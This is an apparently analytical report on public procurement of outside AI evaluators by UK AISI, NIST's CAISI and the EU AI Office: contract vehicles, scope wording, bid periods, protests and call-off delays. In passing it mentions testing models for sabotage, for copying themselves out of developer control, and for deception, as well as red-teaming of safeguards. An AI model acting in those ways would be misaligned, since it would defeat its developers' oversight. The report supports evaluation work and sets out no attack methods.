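| Vehicle | A contract before any order? | Must the buyer buy? | Must the supplier accept an order? | Competition already satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK framework | Yes | No, unless its terms say so | Depends on terms | Partly: call-offs usually need a further competition |
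| UK open framework | Yes, each framework in the series | No, unless its terms say so | Depends on terms | Partly, as for any framework |
| UK DPS | No contract for services, though members accept some terms | No | No | No: a contest for each call-off |
| UK dynamic market | No | No | No | No: an advertised competition for each contract |
| EU framework contract | Yes | No | Depends on terms; repeated refusal may be a breach | Yes, unless the terms require competition to be reopened |
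| GSA Schedule | Yes, with GSA | Not the ordering agency | Yes, for executive-branch orders within the contract's limits | Yes in law, but orders usually need a comparison |
| BPA | No, though a contract may lie beneath it | No | Not under the BPA alone | Depends on how the agency set it up |
| BOA | No | No | Normally no; the BOA states when an order binds | No |
| Single-award IDIQ | Yes | Yes, the minimum | Yes, up to the ceiling | Yes, if the agency competed the contract |
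| Multiple-award IDIQ | Yes | Yes, the minimum for each contractor | Yes once ordered, but it need not compete | Partly: fair opportunity for most orders |

### When an evaluator can decline

If a framework agreement doesn't oblige evaluators to accept work, an evaluator can refuse it on the first morning of the testing window. The institute then has to approach another supplier or repeat the competition, with fewer days left for testing.

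A multiple-award IDIQ contract reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A contractor must perform any task order it receives, but it can avoid receiving one by not competing. The *FAR Overhaul* text allows for this by directing officers to consider how long contractors need to decide whether to respond. An agency can include a contract term that lets it remove a contractor that fails to compete for orders. This could discourage contractors from repeatedly sitting out competitions, though it would do little to prevent a single refusal in a busy month.

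A single-award IDIQ contract or a requirements contract gives the institute the strongest legal claim to an evaluator's services. If the evaluator breaks the contract, the institute can usually end it and recover money, but neither restores lost days of access. The duty to perform helps mainly by giving the evaluator a reason to plan for orders. A guaranteed minimum strengthens that reason, but a small one will not cover the cost of keeping a team available.

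### Closed lists, open lists and how long they last

No new suppliers can join a standard UK framework after its award, as Stephens Scown's *Frameworks Under the Procurement Act 2023* explains. The framework can last up to four years, or eight if it covers only defence and security contracts. A buyer can set a longer term if the nature of the services requires it, but must publish its reasons.

New AI evaluation organisations can appear during a four-year framework. Apollo Research was founded in 2023, and METR became a separate organisation the same year. A four-year framework that closed to applicants in January 2023 would have kept Apollo out until 2027. A listed supplier could have hired Apollo as a subcontractor, but the institute would then have depended on that supplier's choice of partner and probably paid it a margin.

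Hill Dickinson's *Procurement Act 2023 Update 4* contrasts this fixed membership with the dynamic market, which accepts applications throughout its life. The drawback of a dynamic market is that the buyer must hold a competition for every contract. Suppliers on a closed framework have usually competed on quality and price for their places, so the buyer can rely on that comparison when it orders. Members of a dynamic market have shown only that they meet the conditions for joining, so the buyer still has to compare them. If it had no notice of the model, it must do this during the access window.

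An open framework falls between the two, depending on how often the buyer reopens it. If an institute awarded the first framework in January 2027 and waited as long as the Act allows to reopen it, newcomers could first join around the end of 2029. An evaluator that missed that chance could wait almost five years for another, when the series would be about to end. But the Act sets only a minimum number of reopenings, so an institute could hold one every year, outside any access window, if it could spare the staff for the tender.

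Financial limits also affect how long buyers can use a vehicle. Once orders under an IDIQ contract reach the ceiling, the agency can't place more unless it lawfully raises the maximum. A UK framework or DPS has an estimated value. Crown Commercial Service doubled this value for RM6200 when it extended the end date. A test already under way can continue after the vehicle ends, since a task order can run beyond the ordering period and an RM6200 contract can outlast the DPS.

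In the US, an agency can reopen a multiple-award contract through an on-ramp, a set period in which new contractors can join, if the original solicitation and contract provide for one. If the ordering period is longer than five years, the agency must include on-ramps or record why they would not serve the government's interests. The DHS order describes the on-ramp rules as a new part of the regulation, and ExecutiveGov reports that the September proposal would add such procedures to the permanent FAR.

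That rule may never help an AI institute. The FAR normally limits the ordering period to five years for advisory and assistance services, which include studies and evaluations. AI testing could well fall into this category, in which case the contract's ordering period would be too short to make on-ramps compulsory. An institute that wants to admit evaluators founded after the award would have to write on-ramps into the contract from the start.

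## Setting up a vehicle for AI testing and writing its scope

An institute can order a test quickly only if it has a contract vehicle whose scope covers that test. It can set up its own vehicle or use another buyer's. The EU AI Office has come closest to buying tests on call, with contracts that include red-teaming and human studies on demand. UK AISI proposed a framework for similar work in January 2025, but no tender seems to have followed. In August 2025, NIST made agreements for CAISI with five chemistry and biology evaluators, though the wording of the agreements suits building tests better than running them.

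### The UK's proposed framework

On 15 January 2025 UK AISI's parent department gave suppliers early notice of a framework for "Frontier AI Research Services". In DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), officials put its value at £19.5 million over three years, including any extensions, and said that several suppliers would hold places on it. They wanted to hear from organisations offering model evaluations, research, testing, code and human studies in nine fields:

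- use of models for hacking
- chemistry and biology
- attacks on models' safeguards, and ways to strengthen them
- crime
- models that persuade or deceive people
- AI's broader effects on society
- systems that act on their own
- recruitment of people for surveys
- research on models that handle images and sound

The department did not want to hear from firms selling AI digital services, deployment, integration or licences, because it could already reach them by other routes. Officials apparently thought that the government's existing vehicles were adequate for ordinary AI purchases but that specialist testing needed its own.

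They planned an online meeting with suppliers for 6 February and expected to publish the contract notice, which formally opens a competition, on 1 May 2025. They also warned that they might never run the procurement, and they do not seem to have published a contract notice for the framework. The proposal is still useful as a draft because it shows how UK AISI would describe the work if it had its own contracting vehicle.

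### What UK AISI bought instead

UK AISI continued to buy through dynamic purchasing systems, mainly RM6200, the government's existing list for AI services. Two RM6200 contracts from summer 2025 were together worth £10 million, just over half of what the department had expected to spend through the framework over three years.

The first contract went to Rethink Priorities UK on 1 July. The institute wanted a partner to research and evaluate models' cyber skills and ability to act autonomously. According to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), 18 suppliers bid, 13 of them small or medium-sized. The contract is worth up to £5 million, twice the department's initial estimate. The number of bids suggests that a UK framework in this field would have attracted enough applicants.

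The second went to Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, on 21 August. Only two suppliers bid. DSIT (2025) asked for participants and a platform for about 20 uplift studies and 20 to 40 studies of AI's effects on people. An average uplift study would have 200 participants for about four hours each, or about 16,000 hours across the 20 studies. DSIT specified the number, size and length of the studies without naming any model, so the contract doesn't go out of date when a new model appears.

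An older contract shows how an institute can reach many small evaluators through one supplier. In October 2024 the department hired Smarter Society for £2.3 million to administer a fund that would pay for outside evaluations. According to the award notice, the institute wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it held (DSIT, 2025). The contract ended in March 2025. A fund manager can deal with evaluators that would never join a government purchasing system, but it adds another organisation between the institute and the evaluators.

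The purchases continued into 2026 on a smaller scale. The AI Security Institute (2026) again used a dynamic purchasing system, awarding a six-month contract worth £348,959 for research on AI in critical national infrastructure.

UK AISI has therefore managed without its own framework, but each of these contracts covers only one field or one kind of service. For a biology red-team exercise, the institute would need another contract or another call-off, and a call-off requires a competition.

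### CAISI's agreements for chemistry and biology

On 5 March 2025, NIST issued a sources-sought notice for suppliers that could build tests of models' skill at software engineering and AI research, including any capacity for sabotage or for copying themselves out of a developer's control (NIST, 2025). Such notices only gather information about possible suppliers, and it is unclear whether NIST bought anything as a result. NIST warned that registering as a federal supplier can take several weeks, so an evaluator that waits to register until a model arrives would probably miss the access window.

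The chemistry and biology work got further. On 2 April NIST announced a competition for basic ordering agreements (BOAs), which set out terms in writing but don't guarantee any orders. NIST's *DEVELOP EVALUATIONS AND BENCHMARKS FOR ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES* (2025) explained that the centre was already testing models before deployment and that NIST wanted suppliers to "provide or develop resources" for assessing models' chemical and biological capabilities "on an as needed basis".

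Bids were first due on 23 April. NIST amended the solicitation three times to answer suppliers' questions, and the deadline moved to 9 May. NIST also told bidders that it could not award a contract until it received approvals under President Trump's order on cutting government costs.

On 14 August NIST awarded basic ordering agreements to Battelle Memorial Institute, Deloitte Consulting, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. NIST used the simplified procedures that the FAR allows for commercial services, but the process still took 134 days from the first notice, which is longer than any access window proposed so far.

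NIST awarded all five agreements on the same day after a single competition. Some of the companies publicised their awards much later, which can make the agreements look like separate purchases. Signature Science, for example, announced its award on 21 October, according to IC News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA*.

The agreements ran for a year from 18 August 2025, and NIST can extend the ordering period four times, by a year each time. If it uses all four extensions, CAISI can place orders until August 2030. The spending ceiling is $3 million. If the five suppliers share that amount, as the award notice suggests, it would cover 12 biology red-team exercises at $250,000 each, or about one every five months over the five years. CAISI averages about two evaluations a month, so it could send only a small fraction of that work to these suppliers.

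The ceiling also doesn't show how much CAISI has spent, and NIST listed no orders when it announced the awards. The five agreements therefore show that CAISI wanted outside specialists and settled some terms with them, but they don't show that any specialist has tested a model under these agreements.

### CAISI's search for a model host

NIST addressed the problem of short notice more directly when it looked for a company to host open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI is to evaluate such models for national security risks, so it needs enough computing power to run each one. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), a sources-sought notice of 24 February, asked for a host that could support new models within "the first few business days" of release. The host would also have to add capacity quickly without making CAISI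 reserve all of it in advance.

Two weeks later NIST added requirements. CAISI wanted direct use of the host's graphics processors, unfiltered access to the models and security controls, with all data kept in the United States. NIST asked companies to list the government-wide contracts they already held, so it may have hoped to order through one of those. It was also considering whether to reserve the competition for small businesses, as Hansen reported for MeriTalk.

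NIST planned to request quotes by the end of March and make an award by the end of June 2026. There is no clear public sign that it did either. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large open-weight model, in April, so CAISI probably had another way to run such models.

NIST described work on models that did not yet exist and gave the host a time limit that starts when each model becomes available. An institute could do the same for testers, for example by requiring a red team to start within three working days of receiving access. The comparison is limited because a host doesn't supply evaluators, and this one would not have handled models before their release.

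### The EU tender

In spring 2025 the AI Office announced that it would seek contractors to help it supervise general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender's value at €9.08 million. Bids were due on 25 August (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*).

The Commission divided the tender into six lots, parts that suppliers can bid for separately. Five covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which include damage to democratic processes. The sixth was for software, cloud support and methods for testing agents.

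The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT* notice set similar tasks for the five risk lots, though the extent of the tasks varies by lot. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and what level of capability should cause concern. They build new tests that only the Commission holds, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. They also adapt public tests, write a standard procedure for assessing risk, and brief officials on new models and incidents. They provide "ad hoc and on demand services for complex evaluations", such as red-teaming and uplift studies.

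At least two winners have identified themselves. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium for the CBRN lot. It will supply threat models, benchmarks and "assessments of frontier AI models", according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026) listed the other members as SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights, Equistamp and itself. The consultancy Technopolis won the work on sociotechnical risks with partners that include the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The winners of the other four lots are less clear.

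It is also unclear whether the Commission signed framework contracts or ordinary service contracts that include some on-demand work. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) suggests a service contract, as it describes a study that began with a meeting in January 2026, runs to the end of 2028 and includes ad hoc evaluations "as required". If so, the AI Office can request an evaluation under the existing contract without choosing a supplier again.

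The Commission's notice sets no deadline for a contractor to respond to a request, though the full contract may. Without a deadline, a contractor asked on Monday for a red-team exercise could reasonably propose to start the following month.

The budget may limit the on-demand work more than the contracts do. An even split of the €9.08 million would give each lot about €1.5 million, or €500,000 a year, which would also have to cover the workshops, new tests and briefings. One human study a year could take a large part of that.

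SecureBio's account suggests a further limit, because the four jobs it lists for itself over three years are mainly about preparing tests: adapting existing biology tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test, writing new ones, checking their quality against human experts, and building the infrastructure to run them. The consortium may have given red-teaming to another member, but the AI Office should find out which one before it needs people at short notice.

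### Borrowing the defence department's agreements

An American institute can use another agency's vehicle, if that agency agrees, instead of setting up its own. The best candidate is a group of blanket purchase agreements (BPAs) for testing AI, which the US Army's contracting command set up in 2022 for the Department of Defense's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). JAIC announced agreements with 79 suppliers (44 small businesses and 35 large ones), each with a ceiling of up to $15 million. Together the ceilings come to almost $1.2 billion, about 400 times the ceiling on CAISI's BOAs.

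The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) now manages the agreements. Any US government agency can order from them without paying a fee, according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*. The services include buying, developing, integrating and operating tools for testing AI, and using those tools "to conduct AI testing on AI models and software". That wording refers to running tests more clearly than anything in CAISI's own agreements.

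The main weakness is the choice of suppliers. The Army chose them before METR and Apollo existed in their present form, for a customer that wanted to test military software and autonomous machines. Some of the 79 suppliers may have chemists or biologists, but the Army did not select them for that. An institute could ask a listed firm to hire a specialist evaluator as a subcontractor, but this would put more people between the institute and the test.

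CDAO gives no end date for the agreements and does not list the orders that agencies have placed. Before relying on the agreements, the NIST centre would have to confirm that they are still open and that a civilian agency has used them for this kind of work. It would also have to check how CDAO expects buyers to compare the suppliers, since a BPA does not always specify this.

### What puts an order outside the scope

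A buyer can use a vehicle to order work without a full competition only if suppliers could have known, when they bid for the vehicle, that they were competing for that work. If a buyer sets up a vehicle for roof repairs and uses it to order a new hospital, builders who would have wanted the hospital never had a chance to bid.

In the UK, a call-off must be for services of the kind the framework describes. A buyer cannot use the framework to avoid running a competition for anything else. If it does, a supplier that lost the chance to compete can go to court, which may award damages or in some cases set the contract aside.

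A buyer can also go outside the scope by changing a contract it has already awarded. Under section 74 of the Procurement Act 2023, a change is substantial if it leads to services "of a kind not already provided for in the contract", alters the contract's length by more than 10 per cent, or materially shifts the bargain in the supplier's favour. The buyer normally needs a new competition for a substantial change, but there are exceptions, including one for changes that the original contract unambiguously provides for.

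Contracts under RM6200 remain subject to the 2015 regulations, which are worded differently but have a similar effect. The regulations forbid changes that make a contract materially different in character, extend its scope considerably, or would have attracted other bidders if the buyer had announced them at the start.

Suppose UK AISI hires a company to write 500 biology questions, then asks it to spend three weeks attacking the safeguards of an unreleased model. Both jobs need biologists and concern the same risk, but an organisation with a strong red team might have ignored the first job and bid for the second. UK AISI would therefore have trouble defending the change unless the original contract had mentioned red-teaming.

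The test in American law is much the same. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) compares an order's type of work, duration and cost with those of the contract it was placed under. It also considers whether the original solicitation gave bidders fair warning of such an order. If the order is materially different from the contract, the agency should have held a separate competition.

Courts allow new technology to be added to an existing contract when the contract allows for technical progress. In *AT&T v. Wiltel* (1993), a federal appeals court let the government add faster data circuits to a large telecommunications contract without a new competition. The contract covered a broad range of services and provided for improvements in technology, so the court held that bidders could have foreseen the change. By the same logic, a contract to test advanced AI models should cover a model designed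 after the bidders competed.

Scope matters even for small US orders. Suppliers generally can't protest to GAO about a civilian agency's task order worth $10 million or less, but they can protest an order of any value if they argue that it exceeds the contract's scope, period or maximum value. A protest over a $250,000 red-team exercise could therefore stop the work and last longer than the testers' access to the model.

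The risk is smaller under CAISI's BOAs because NIST must seek competition for each order. If CAISI ordered something the BOAs did not describe, it would lose the benefit of the agreed terms, but it would not be substituting the earlier competition for a new one. Under a single-award indefinite-delivery contract, the agency does rely on the earlier competition, so it has to write the scope more carefully.

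### Describing a model that does not exist yet

A scope can easily be too narrow if it defines the models to be tested by their present technology. Before UK AISI changed its name in 2025, DSIT sought a supplier to develop "large language model" evaluations in chemistry and biology (DSIT, *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*). It used RM6200 for a similar set of automated tests, also limited to language models (DSIT, *AI Safety Institute*). Either description might exclude a specialised model that designs proteins and produces no text. Signature Science, by contrast, expects its work for CAISI to cover both general models and specialised chemical and biological ones.

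A second mistake is to name only the deliverable. "Evaluation" can mean a set of questions or putting those questions to a model, so the buyer and supplier of "evaluations" may have different ideas of what the supplier must do. The scope should use separate verbs for designing a test, running it and interpreting the results.

The scope should also mention unreleased models and versions with reduced safeguards, because they affect who can bid. An evaluator without secure premises might compete to test public models but have no interest in handling a developer's most sensitive product. If the institute mentions unreleased models only when it places an order, that evaluator's rivals could complain that the work has changed.

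An institute might write something like this:

> The supplier will design and run tests of general-purpose and specialised AI models, and of systems built on them, and interpret the results. The models may be unreleased, and their developers may have reduced or removed safeguards. Tests may cover chemical, biological and cyber risks, autonomous behaviour, and closely related risks of serious harm. The tests may include red-teaming and studies with human participants.

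This wording covers the assumed biology red-team exercise regardless of who makes the model or when it arrives. It does not cover hosting the model or advising on legislation. The phrase "closely related risks" gives the institute some room to test for dangers nobody has yet described, but probably not enough to order a study of AI's effect on wages.

A broader description would avoid more disputes about scope but make the original competition less useful. A buyer that asks for "AI research" has to compare hackers, virologists and survey companies, and the winners may be firms that are passable at everything. Suppliers also find it hard to price work that could be almost anything. Day rates help, because a virologist can quote one without knowing which model she will test.

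Another option is to divide the framework into lots. The Commission's lots let a biology consortium compete only against others in its field. UK AISI's proposed framework had nine fields but no lots, so suppliers would have competed for places on a single list and the institute would have had to distinguish the specialists later. But lots can also create gaps. A test of whether an agent could hack a laboratory and then use its equipment to make a toxin would fall partly under cyber offence and partly under CBRN.

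### Building a test or running one on an unreleased model

The table applies each description to the assumed case, a biology red-team exercise on an unreleased model. It covers only scope, so a "yes" does not mean the institute could place the order in time.

| Vehicle or contract | Position | Does it cover running tests? | Does it cover the assumed case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's proposed framework | Proposed in January 2025; no tender apparent | Yes | Yes, had it gone ahead |
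| RM6200 | Open until 2029 | Probably; UK AISI has bought evaluation work through it | Probably, with a new call-off |
| Rethink Priorities contract | Awarded in July 2025 | Probably | No; it covers cyber and autonomy |
| Prolific contract | Awarded in August 2025 | Only by supplying participants and a platform | No |
| CAISI's BOAs | Awarded in August 2025 | Unclear | Arguably |
| CAISI's model host | Sought in February 2026; award unclear | No | No |
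| EU CBRN lot | Awarded by February 2026 | Yes, on demand | Probably; the notice doesn't mention release |
| Defence BPAs | Set up in 2022; current position unclear | Yes | Doubtful for specialist biology |

CAISI's BOAs are the hardest to classify. Their title refers to developing evaluations and benchmarks, and NIST described the centre itself as the body that tests models, which suggests that suppliers make the tests and CAISI runs them. But NIST also asked suppliers to "provide" resources for assessing models, and a team of biologists who can attack a model's safeguards is arguably such a resource. Signature Science seems to read the agreement this way. Its announcement linked the BOA to testing before deployment and described how its experts probe models for dangerous answers. A supplier's press release cannot widen the scope NIST advertised, but it suggests that at least one bidder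 expected orders for testing.

For the EU, the doubt is about whether unreleased models are covered, rather than about the activity. The Commission's notice covers general-purpose AI models without distinguishing released from unreleased ones, but it is based on the AI Act's powers over companies that place models on the market. If a developer voluntarily offered early access, the AI Office would want its lawyers to confirm that the contractors could help with a test outside a formal investigation.

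A contract that covers only building the test is enough for an automated test that the institute's own staff can run, but not for a red-team exercise, which depends on the specialists' judgement. The simplest remedy is to include running the test as an option in the same contract, with a price and a starting time, so that all bidders know about it from the beginning.

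## Orders that need a further competition

When a vehicle has several suppliers, an institute must usually hold a further competition among them before placing an order. Under RM6200, the purchasing system that UK AISI mainly uses, suppliers must have at least ten days to bid. That minimum takes up almost all the testing time in a three-week access window. US and EU rules set no fixed minimum for most orders, so competitions there can be much shorter. Purchases have often taken far longer than the law requires. Of five UK AISI call-offs with public dates, two began more than three months after bids were due.

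### The steps under RM6200

An institute can choose its contract terms and draft most of the specification months before it has a model to test. GCA, the agency that runs RM6200, publishes standard terms that a buyer can add to a contract, including schedules on key staff, background checks, security and secret matters. It also encourages buyers to talk to suppliers before they use its filters.

The formal steps begin when the buyer filters the suppliers and exports a list, which it must use within two working days. It must then invite every supplier on the list to bid. According to Crown Commercial Service's *Dynamic Purchasing Systems* (2016), the official guidance on these systems, this is because suppliers join by showing that they can do the type of work, without offering a price, so the buyer can't tell which one offers the best value until it has bids for a particular job. For the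 same reason, the buyer can't award even a small contract directly to one supplier unless only one eligible supplier has joined the relevant category.

If the filters for a biology red-team exercise return 40 suppliers, all 40 learn that UK AISI wants biologists to attack a model within weeks. Although the invitation isn't public, the institute would probably still leave out the names of the model and its developer, which makes the work harder for suppliers to price.

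Regulation 34 of *The Public Contracts Regulations 2015* (2015) gives suppliers at least ten calendar days to bid, counted from the date the buyer sends the invitation. Councils and other public bodies outside central government can set a shorter deadline if every invited supplier agrees. UK AISI can't do this because it is part of a central government department.

The ten-day rule still applies to RM6200. The Procurement Act 2023 revoked the 2015 regulations, but *The Procurement Act 2023 (Commencement No. 3 and Transitional and Saving Provisions)* (2024) kept them in force for purchasing systems that already existed. For those systems, it changed only the rules on how long they can last and how buyers report invoice payments.

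After the deadline, a panel scores the bids. It must use the award criteria from the notice that set up the system, though it can make them more precise for a particular order. The regulations set no minimum time for scoring, so a well-prepared panel with three bids could choose a winner in a day.

An evaluator that isn't on RM6200 when the model arrives will probably miss the competition, because Crown Commercial Service has ten working days to decide on an application, or 15 in a difficult case. Listed evaluators can also choose not to bid, so an institute could wait ten days and receive no bids from biologists. Crown Commercial Service tells buyers that they cannot remove a supplier for declining to bid.

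### Whether to hold a standstill

*The Public Contracts Regulations 2015* normally require a standstill, a waiting period between telling bidders the result and signing the contract. It lasts ten days when the buyer sends the result electronically. Contracts under a purchasing system or a framework agreement are exempt, so UK AISI can sign as soon as it has chosen a winner and the department has approved the contract.

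If a buyer breaks the rules for a contest under a purchasing system, a court can in some cases cancel the resulting contract. Some buyers hold a voluntary standstill because it protects them against cancellation on that ground.

But waiting also gives a losing bidder time to stop the purchase. Capital Law (2025), a British law firm, explains that a court challenge automatically prevents the buyer from signing the contract, unless it has already signed. An institute with a short access window has good reason to skip the standstill if its officials have followed the bidding rules carefully, because no likely dispute over a £200,000 contract would justify losing ten days of the window.

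### Shorter contests under a UK framework

UK AISI could run a faster competition through a framework set up under the Procurement Act 2023. The Act sets minimum bidding periods for full tenders but no fixed period for competitions among suppliers already on a framework, though the buyer must still give them a reasonable time. For a biology red-team with agreed day rates and standard terms, three working days might be enough, because each supplier would only have to name its team, describe its approach and confirm its dates.

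The framework that UK AISI proposed in January 2025 would have come under the new Act because its formal competition was due to start in May. The institute continued to use RM6200, which avoided the work of setting up a framework but meant accepting the ten-day minimum on every order.

RM6200's eventual replacement could be slower. If GCA replaces it with a dynamic market, each purchase will need a public tender notice, and authorities will no longer be able to just invite everyone on the list, as Local Government Lawyer points out. An institute could recover some time by publishing a planned procurement notice, an early announcement that allows a shorter bidding period later. It would have to do this well before the tender, so it could not wait until a developer offered access.

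### Fair opportunity under American contracts

In the US, the steps for placing an order under a multiple-award IDIQ contract depend mainly on the order's value. The table shows the usual steps for a civilian agency under the codified FAR, with the thresholds in force since October 2025.

| Value of the task order | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 | Choose any contractor on the vehicle |
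| Over $15,000, up to $350,000 | Consider every contractor fairly, but it need not contact them all if it already has enough information |
| Over $350,000, up to $7.5 million | Tell every contractor about the work and how it will choose, and consider every offer |
| Over $7.5 million | Also allow a reasonable time for replies, disclose the main selection factors, explain the choice in writing and offer losing bidders a debriefing |
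| Over $10 million | Also expect that losing bidders may protest to the GAO |

The rules for orders up to $350,000 are useful for AI testing, and they cover the American biology red-team in the assumed case, which costs $250,000. If the contracting officer already has each contractor's rates, staff qualifications and record of past work, she can use them to compare the contractors and issue the order the same day. She has to consider every contractor for each order, so she can't just rotate orders among them or always choose the same one by default.

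The information must also be recent enough to support a fair choice. An institute could ask every contractor for a one-page monthly update listing which specialists are free and what they have worked on lately. A contractor that sent its update would have a fair chance at an order without writing a new proposal.

Above $350,000, the officer has to notify all the contractors, but the FAR still sets no minimum number of days for their replies. She could ask for short proposals within three days or hear oral presentations. But a very short deadline might produce only one offer, which would weaken any claim that the price was competitive.

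### Orders under Schedules and BPAs

GSA Schedule orders follow separate rules. For services that need a description of the work, an officer placing an order between $15,000 and $350,000 normally sends a request for quotes to at least three Schedule suppliers. For a larger order, the officer can post the request on eBuy, GSA's online system for quotes, or contact enough suppliers to reasonably expect three quotes. The rules set no minimum response time.

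Three suppliers are easier to handle than the 40 in the RM6200 example. The officer can also choose which three to ask, so she can approach specialists directly if they hold Schedule contracts for the work. Many AI evaluators are small non-profits or university teams, which may not hold such contracts.

An agency that has BPAs with several Schedule suppliers can usually choose among them for a $250,000 order using information on file. Above $350,000, it has to ask all the BPA holders that offer the service for quotes. GSA's proposal to move these rules into its own supplement could change the details, so an institute should check them before building a procedure around the current thresholds.

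### Protests that stop the work

A contractor can protest a task order of $10 million or less under an IDIQ contract only on the ground that the order exceeds the contract's scope, period or maximum value. The contractor can take other complaints, such as unfair scoring, to the agency's task-order ombudsman, but doing so does not suspend the work.

This protection does not cover Schedule orders. The GAO hears protests about them at any value, so a supplier that lost a $250,000 Schedule order could protest how the agency compared the quotes. An order under a basic ordering agreement can probably be protested at any value too, because it is legally a new contract. This matters to the NIST centre, whose chemistry and biology evaluators hold such agreements.

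The timing of a protest can do more damage than its result. If the GAO notifies an agency of a protest within ten days of the award, the agency normally has to suspend the work while the GAO decides. In the assumed case, a protest on the eighth day could stop a red-team exercise that had barely started. The agency can continue the work if it finds that it can't wait because of urgent and compelling circumstances. A dangerous model close to release might qualify, but an official has to write down the reasons and a senior official has to approve them. An IDIQ contract is therefore safer than the Schedule for small urgent tests, even though both allow a fast order.

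### Reopening competition in the EU

When the European Commission reopens competition under a framework contract, it invites the contractors on that framework, or in the relevant lot, to bid for a specific contract. EU rules do not set a fixed number of days for bidding, but the deadline must suit the complexity of the work. The Commission can sign the specific contract without a standstill period.

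National authorities that use a dynamic purchasing system (DPS) have less freedom to set bid deadlines, because the EU procurement directive requires them to allow at least ten days. The UK's 2015 rule came from that directive.

The AI Office may rarely need to reopen competition for AI tests. It seems to have chosen a single contractor or consortium for each lot whose winner is known, so it would have nobody else to invite. Delays are more likely to come from agreeing the details of each test with that contractor.

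### The 15-day window at the legal minimum

The assumed access window is fifteen working days. The evaluators' accounts and instructions take two days and the report takes three, which leaves ten for ordering and testing combined.

Under RM6200, UK AISI could filter the suppliers and send the invitation on the first Monday. The earliest lawful deadline for bids would be Thursday of the second week. If the panel scored the bids and the department signed the contract the next day, the evaluators would get their accounts on Monday and Tuesday of the third week. The reporting period would start that Wednesday, so the evaluators would have no time for testing.

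If the panel worked through Thursday night and the contract were signed early on Friday, the evaluators would gain one day. The table compares these results with those of the other routes. The contests are assumed to last three days, with one more day for scoring and signature.

| Route | Working days to order | Working days left for testing |
|---|---|---|
| RM6200, one day for scoring and signature | 10 | 0 |
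| RM6200, scoring overnight | 9 | 1 |
| UK framework under the 2023 Act, three-day contest | 4 | 6 |
| US multiple-award IDIQ, choice from information on file | 1 | 9 |
| US multiple-award IDIQ or Schedule, three-day contest | 4 | 6 |

Advance notice adds more testing time than scoring bids faster does. If the developer gave UK AISI five working days' notice, the institute could start the RM6200 competition at once and have five days for testing. With ten days' notice, it would have all ten days for testing. The specification would not have to name the model, but it would need a flexible start date and a way to cancel if the developer changed its mind.

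These counts assume that officials have written the specification, secured the money and arranged for someone to approve the contract before access begins. They are the best the ordering rules allow, and an institute should not plan on achieving them every time.

### How long UK AISI's call-offs took

Contracts Finder, the UK government's public register of contracts, lists bid deadlines for five UK AISI call-offs. Two concerned the security of AI models. The institute hired Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, to find new attacks on advanced models and ways to defend against them. Pattern Labs' researchers were to meet an institute researcher each week (Contracts Finder, 2024). Faculty, a British AI company, surveyed how attackers might get round the safeguards of selected closed-source systems (Contracts Finder, 2024).

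Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was contracted to build capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text (Contracts Finder, 2025). Smarter Society administered the institute's evaluation fund under another contract (Contracts Finder, 2025). The most recent of the five contracts went to the research institute RAND Europe for methods of monitoring AI risks in national infrastructure (Contracts Finder, 2026).

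| Work and supplier | Value | Bid deadline | Days from deadline to award | Days from deadline to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming research, Pattern Labs | £459,875 | 6 June 2024 | 103 | 103 |
| Capture-the-flag tests, Rethink Priorities | £545,000 | 22 August 2024 | 103 | 103 |
| Safeguard survey, Faculty | £298,630 | 16 September 2024 | 30 | 56 |
| Infrastructure monitoring, RAND Europe | £348,959 | 5 December 2025 | 14 | 31 |
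| Fund administration, Smarter Society | £2,300,000 | 9 October 2024 | 12 | 12 |

The start date is a safer measure than the award date. The two dates are the same for three of the contracts, so officials may have entered the day they signed the contract as the award date, instead of the day they chose the winner. If so, the 103 days would include any negotiations with Pattern Labs and Rethink Priorities. The median delay is 56 days when measured by start date.

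Even the fastest of these purchases would not have fitted the assumed window of 19 days, from the first Monday to the third Friday. Smarter Society started 12 days after the bid deadline, and its competitors must have had at least ten days to bid before that, which makes at least 22 calendar days. By the same count, RAND Europe's contract would have taken at least 41 days, though its start date fell just after the Christmas holidays.

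The largest contract was also the quickest, so size doesn't seem to explain the differences. The two slowest involved the most specialised technical work, which is harder to score than fund administration. Other causes are just as plausible. The UK held a general election on 4 July 2024, four weeks after the Pattern Labs deadline, and a new government took office before the award. Smarter Society's contract had to end on 31 March 2025, the last day of the government's financial year, so officials had a reason to start it quickly.

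The dates start at the bid deadline. None of the notices gives the day UK AISI sent its invitation, so the length of each competition is unknown. The notices also omit the time officials spent writing the specification and obtaining approval. The purchases therefore took longer than the dates show, perhaps by months.

The officials may not have been trying to buy quickly, though. The five notices do not mention an access window, and most of the work was research or building tests, which an institute can plan well ahead. A delay of 103 days on a nine-month research contract suggests that UK AISI would need a different procedure for urgent work, with staff ready to score bids and sign contracts, but it doesn't prove that the same team would take as long to buy an urgent red-team.

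Five contracts are also too few to establish a typical delay, and the institute has made other call-offs. For example, DSIT used RM6200 for a set of biology tests. It used another system, RM6126, for a laboratory trial. According to DSIT, people with varying expertise carried out a biology task in the trial with help from internet search, a language model or a human expert. Some notices are hard to find or appear late. The capture-the-flag contract is filed under surveillance systems, and DSIT published its notice on 2 October 2025, two days after the contract ended.

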